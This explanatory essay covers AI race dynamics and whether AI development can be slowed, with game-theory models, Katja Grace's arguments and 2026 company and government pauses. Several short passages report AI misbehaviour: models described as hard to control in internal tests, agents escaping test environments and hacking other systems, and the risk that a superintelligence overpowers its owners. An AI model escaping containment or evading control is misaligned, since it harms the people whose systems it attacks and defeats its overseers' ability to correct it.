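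In the example's terms, Aschenbrenner puts $L$ close to zero. A dictator with superintelligence could use robot police and near-perfect lie detection to make his rule permanent, and Aschenbrenner thinks the Chinese Communist Party might do so. He also recognizes the danger of losing control. He says that a neck-and-neck race would be the worst situation, and wants the United States far enough ahead to "cash in" part of its lead, perhaps by pausing for six months to work on safety. He considers a treaty "fanciful" because the incentive to break out of it would be too strong.

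A large lead does change the calculation. If racing guaranteed that you would win, at the same 20% risk as before, it would be worth 80 compared with $0.8L$, and you should race for any $L$ below 100. But it is hard to get a large lead and then use it to pause. A rival who sees you racing may speed up, or steal your work, as Aschenbrenner himself fears. The leader would also have to stop when it had the most to lose by stopping. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Grace said she doesn't necessarily expect a leading company to pick that moment well, or to pause for long.

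Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has similarly argued that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hopes this would lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. In a later, gloomier essay, as Quartz summarised it, he argued that the prize is so glittering that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow down, even if the risks are enormous.

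American officials use much the same language, usually without the worry. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" human-level AI. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and in September 2026 the president declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which collects these statements, points out that Aschenbrenner assumed the government would use its lead to work on safety, and that the administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. If the government doesn't use its lead that way, his plan results in either the neck-and-neck race he warned against or a lead that does nothing for safety.

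### Electricity had no winner

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander makes a separate argument that would apply even if AI were perfectly safe. Thomas Edison perhaps won the electricity race and got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world and every developed country has electricity. Cars and computers followed the same pattern. Alexander says nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't, whereas being two years behind on AI means having slightly worse AI.

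Alexander allows one exception, a fast takeoff, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that a country six months behind one day could face a rival with starships the next. The race would then have a finish line, but alignment would also be hardest, because nobody would have time to fix the AI at one level of ability before it reached the next. Alexander complains that people inconsistently treat AI as too ordinary to be dangerous and too important to lose.

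Aschenbrenner doesn't fit that complaint, since he believes in both the danger and the prize. His Gulf War arithmetic also describes an intermediate case, in which a lead of a year or two is decisive but nothing happens overnight. It is unclear whether anyone could hold such a lead. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the China analyst Dan Wang, who thinks Chinese labs are close enough to follow soon after any American breakthrough, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb. Roggeveen adds that getting the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War but much less clearly in the Cold War. If the side that comes second gets the same technology a year later, $L$ is high and there is little to gain from racing.

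Alexander would give $L$ a high value even after a fast takeoff. He argues that there would be so much wealth that any ruler could let everyone live in a utopia unless he were a sadist, and he thinks Xi Jinping isn't a sadist. Aschenbrenner and Alexander could agree on the chance of ruin and still disagree completely about whether to race. No experiment will show what an unchallengeable Chinese government would do, and Alexander seems too confident about something so hard to reverse.

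### A trap for those who believe in the prize

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. It argues that a rival nuclear power would then see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the work was done. The United States could avoid an attack if its rivals hadn't noticed the stakes, but then it would have nobody to race. It could try to hide the project, which is hard at that scale. Rivals might also hold off because they thought they could win, but then the race would be close, with no margin for safety.

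The same premises make losing control of AI worse. An AI that can overpower every army can also overpower its owner's, and a leap big enough to outpace all rivals leaves little time to develop controls. Even an obedient system would give the few people who command it the means to stage a coup, threatening the democracy that the race is supposed to defend.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state should therefore hold back if it expects the other to. The game has the same structure as Grace's mixed game and the same weakness, which is that a state should race if it expects its rival to race.

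In one example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds it, and the US government considers Chinese dominance no better than extinction. A government that cares most about its own survival will therefore build superintelligence. But if inspections could reduce the chance that China builds it to below 10%, the same government would hold back.

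The example sets $L$ at zero, as people did in the Cold War when they said "better dead than Red". But the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would burn off the atmosphere, said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind.

### What formal models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the classic model of an AI race. Each of $n$ teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ from 0 to 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. The $L$ of 60 in the worked example corresponds to an enmity of 0.4.

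Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. Cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. The cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if $\mu$ is at least $en$. With two teams, a $\mu$ of 0.5 and the maximum enmity of 1, each team settles on a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. At an enmity of 0.5 it is 50%, and at 0.25 it is zero. Five teams with maximum enmity bring it to 90%. Knowledge makes things worse too. If the two hostile teams learn how skilled they are, the risk goes from 75% to about 83%, because weak teams and close rivals then know that they need to gamble.

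So a race to the bottom can happen among rational teams, which counts against the idea that racing must be a mistake. But because somebody always builds the AI in this model, it can be used to predict how carelessly teams will race, not to judge whether they should have entered. It also can't represent someone like Compton at full enmity, because a rival's victory is then exactly as bad as disaster.

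*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing option of pausing. Two states, one ahead and one behind, each choose either to pause or to race at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe can far exceed the value of a safe win. Both states pause out of self-interest if the harm is large enough, and both race if it is small, especially if they are almost level. Between these extremes, the states may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause out of fear while the laggard races to take advantage. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive. Roussel and colleagues think that there is limited room for a moratorium at present, but that it grows as governments come to fear the technology more.

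Grace is therefore right that people racing doesn't prove there is an arms race. But ruling one out requires estimating $L$ and the added risk, and in the trust dilemma a state also needs to know what its rival is doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. But the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a moratorium, notes that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. One company's plan isn't a national programme, though it could become one if Beijing concludes that Washington is racing to build superintelligence.

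Grace told Hear This Idea that the United States might test this by slowing down a lot on its own and seeing how that looked from China. She called the proposal wild. A promise to hold back if the other side does still implies that rushing would be in your interest, whereas stopping unasked is a sacrifice that signals you think AI is dangerous. This might well work in a trust dilemma, but in the lopsided case that Roussel and colleagues describe, it would give the laggard a chance to catch up.

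## Whether AI can be slowed, and who has set its pace

Grace's argument about control matters in practice only if someone can choose how fast AI develops. When she wrote her 2022 essay, many people who feared AI assumed that nobody could. By her account, they had spent about fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, and when that proved too hard, they still thought it deluded to ask people not to build the dangerous kind. Her first guess was that people should "probably" try to slow AI, but she mainly wanted them to stop dismissing the idea without thinking about it.

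Slowing AI can mean three things in Grace's essay. Progress as a whole might slow, for instance because funding fell. People and money might move from dangerous research to other research. Or researchers might halt one kind of work until they were confident it was safe, which could mean never resuming it.

### Technologies that people held back

Grace disputes the common view that if a technology is possible and useful, somebody will build it whatever anyone else does. She lists valuable technologies that people seem to have slowed drastically out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. Countries barely pursue cloning or the genetic modification of people, although doing so might make them more competitive, and they came to hold back without any explicit agreement. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

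Strep A bacteria kill about 500,000 people a year, and Grace writes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of vaccines against them from the 1970s to the 2000s. That slightly overstates the FDA's 1979 rule, which barred strep A material from one class of bacterial vaccines. The agency revoked the rule in 2005 as obsolete and as a perceived impediment to new vaccines. The correction doesn't weaken her case much, since it suggests that a rule can slow a field without banning it entirely.

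Her best-documented example is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Grace told Hear This Idea that some researchers in the 1970s were putting cancer-causing genes into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, until somebody realised that the bacteria might spread from person to person and cause a global disaster. A group of scientists called for a moratorium, and the field observed it though many researchers opposed it. One objector said, roughly, that scientists have to go into the jungle even if a tiger may eat them. A conference at Asilomar in California then sorted experiments by danger and set rules for each class.

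The conference's summary statement, which the biochemist Paul Berg and four colleagues published in 1975, supports this account. They recommended that most of the work go ahead with precautions matched to the risk, and that researchers put off a few kinds of experiment, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. But the original pause lasted only about seven months, from July 1974, when Berg's group called for the moratorium, to the conference the following February.

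It also came before there was much money in genetic engineering. Grace said on the podcast that slowing a technology is probably easier before particular people stand to get "piles of money next year". AI is well past that point. Anthropic had a record stock market flotation less than two weeks before the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026).

Grace thinks economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould kills bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This is good evidence that people can overlook something valuable for a long time, but nobody is overlooking AI. Her list of technologies that people have held back includes only successes, so it is evidence that restraint is possible,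 but not of how often it works. Few of those technologies offer military power, whereas nuclear weapons do, and several countries built them anyway.

### Coordination without a world government

Grace points out that people coordinate in many ways. Those who call coordination hopeless usually imagine just one, a treaty that every country signs and is tempted to break. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to. Even people who find Victorian clothes beautiful almost never wear them in the street, because it isn't done. Norms about acceptable speech can spread from a small group of believers if people fear being punished for not punishing others. Countries with similar interests can also end up with similar laws without negotiating them.

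If AI were almost certain to kill whoever built it, accurate information would be nearly enough to stop people from building it. But most researchers put the risk far lower, and accurate information has been hard to get. Anthropic (2026) explains that the company had hoped that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models reached what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but those tests are too weak to establish that the risk is high. Laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are out before the results arrive.

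Social pressure needs less proof, and so do many of the practical measures Grace lists. Governments could restrict the supply of AI chips. Researchers could publish less, or agree in advance on what would make them stop. In the 1940s the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues kept nuclear research from helping Germany by delaying publication. Authors sent papers to journals to establish that they had got there first, and asked the editors to hold them.

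### Who gets slowed, and for how long

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected on LessWrong that such efforts will probably penalise the most careful developers. If the public demands limits on companies trying to build human-level AI, the limits may restrict companies that have safety teams and admit what they are building, but not those that say they are only making powerful tools.

Grace replies that careful developers matter less than people think. If nobody knows how to align a powerful AI, it will be just as deadly when a nice person switches it on. She told Hear This Idea that being on the side of good "isn't necessarily going to buy you almost anything". Her argument is persuasive if alignment is far from solved, but weaker if the careful companies are the ones likely to solve it or to stop when they see trouble, because slowing them then also removes some of the safety work.

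Grace answers that the people who call worldwide coordination too hard happily attempt enormously hard technical problems. She also asks who "we" are when someone says that we can't slow down because China won't. If only fear of China keeps the United States from accepting limits, China is well placed to propose them. She doesn't find people hard to convince. A make-up artist at Sephora ranted to her about the dangers of AI, and a driver in Santiago agreed with her. When she wrote to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, perhaps a hundred wrote back, much as Americans do.

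These anecdotes don't show much, since it's easy for a driver to agree with a passenger. Polling is better evidence, and it supports her view. In October 2026 AP-NORC, an American polling partnership, published a survey under the headline "Most adults think AI is developing too fast". Grace thinks regulators wouldn't need to understand AI to act on that feeling, because ignorant regulation slows things down every day. She is probably right, but this doesn't address Shah's worry about who gets slowed.

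Shah's other objection was about "overhang", the stock of unused computing power and better methods that builds up while nobody is training larger models. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run triples every year. If companies stop for two years while the supply of chips keeps growing, the first model after the pause can use nine times as much computing power as the last one before it. In this example, the pause wouldn't delay a model of that size, but it would remove the smaller steps that would have given people more chances to notice problems.

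A pause might also slow the growth of computing power, because companies with no new models to sell have less reason to buy chips. If computing power only doubled each year during a two-year pause on training, it would end at four times its starting level and take about nine more months to reach nine times. The pause would therefore cause a delay of roughly nine months.

Grace acknowledged this danger on the podcast, saying that slowing the consequences of AI without slowing the underlying progress could make things worse. In 2022 she wrote that such considerations "could basically all go either way". Limiting the supply of chips would address the part of the objection about computing power, but not the part about better methods. She nevertheless signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. She reasoned that a short pause would teach people that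 pausing is possible, and so make a longer one more likely.

### The closing claim

*Winning the power to lose* ends with Grace writing, "Luckily I don't think the Accelerationists have won control of the wheel," and adding that this improves their chances of winning the future. She gives no reasons for thinking they lack control. She first published the essay six days after Donald Trump won the 2024 US presidential election.

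The line was still there when she reposted the essay in May 2025, and two readers challenged it. Mitchell Porter asked her to expand on it and to say whether she would count any actual Silicon Valley faction as accelerationist. Grace did not reply in the thread. Expertium linked to a LessWrong post on the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and concluded that accelerationists were "winning by a pretty big margin". There, the US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's closing declaration.

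Expertium's evidence was good but narrow, because companies decide when to train models, within whatever limits governments set, and a summit declaration doesn't control that timing.

### The companies

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy under which it would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives much the same reason as Shah, that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company also thought it might be impossible to put some of its planned safeguards in place alone.

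In its February policy, Anthropic still promised to delay models powerful enough to compress roughly two years of AI progress into one, but only in two situations. If it had a clear lead, it would wait until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until the lead was gone. If all its close competitors could make such a case, it would wait until it could too. Neither promise applies when Anthropic has no clear lead and even one close competitor can't make that case. That is a large gap, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

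By November 2026, some of the pressure to slow down came from inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest models, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even to its own detriment.

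Six days later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had done so. It had put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January at the earliest. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on making models more capable to work on safety, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Grace counts both steps, halting one kind of work and moving people away from it, among the ways of slowing AI.

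OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. The proposal would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raise that limit as safety techniques improved. According to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused the training and testing of its strongest model in September to work on safety, which put it at some competitive disadvantage. Sam Altman, whose return to OpenAI in 2023 was supposed to be a victory for accelerationists, wrote that he loved accelerating technology but loved humanity more.

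These losses are real but small, and few people would have predicted them at the time of the Paris summit. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. But six weeks is about a seventeenth of the two-year pause that Ryan Greenblatt proposed, and Grace's doubt that a leading company would pause for long has so far proved right. Anthropic says it will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready in January, which will be a better test of its intentions.

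### The governments

The US government has mostly let AI companies set the pace. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. California and New York have passed laws that make leading developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These laws may embarrass a careless company, but they don't require it to slow down.

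President Trump's language changed more than his policy did during the autumn. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Meanwhile, Amodei was asking for a law that would let regulators halt the training of the most powerful models and limit how fast AI improves itself, 凤凰网 reported. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

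The European Union has gone further. The Next Web reported that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028. Its strongest threat is to keep a model off the European market, which wouldn't necessarily stop a company from training the model in America and using it internally.

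On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to his office. The compact has not yet been agreed, and a British AI law will probably have to wait for it.

Accelerationists have therefore won the decisions that matter most for speed. The leading companies are still building more powerful AI, Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to stop if its safeguards fall behind, and no US federal law limits the pace. The cautious have won disclosure laws in two states, legal powers in Europe over what companies may sell, and two voluntary pauses by the companies. Most of the American public seems to agree with them, but they haven't turned that support into a limit on training.

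The recent pauses suggest Grace was right that the accelerationists didn't have sole control. But she called this lucky, and it now depends heavily on a few executives who can resume training whenever they decide they have waited long enough.
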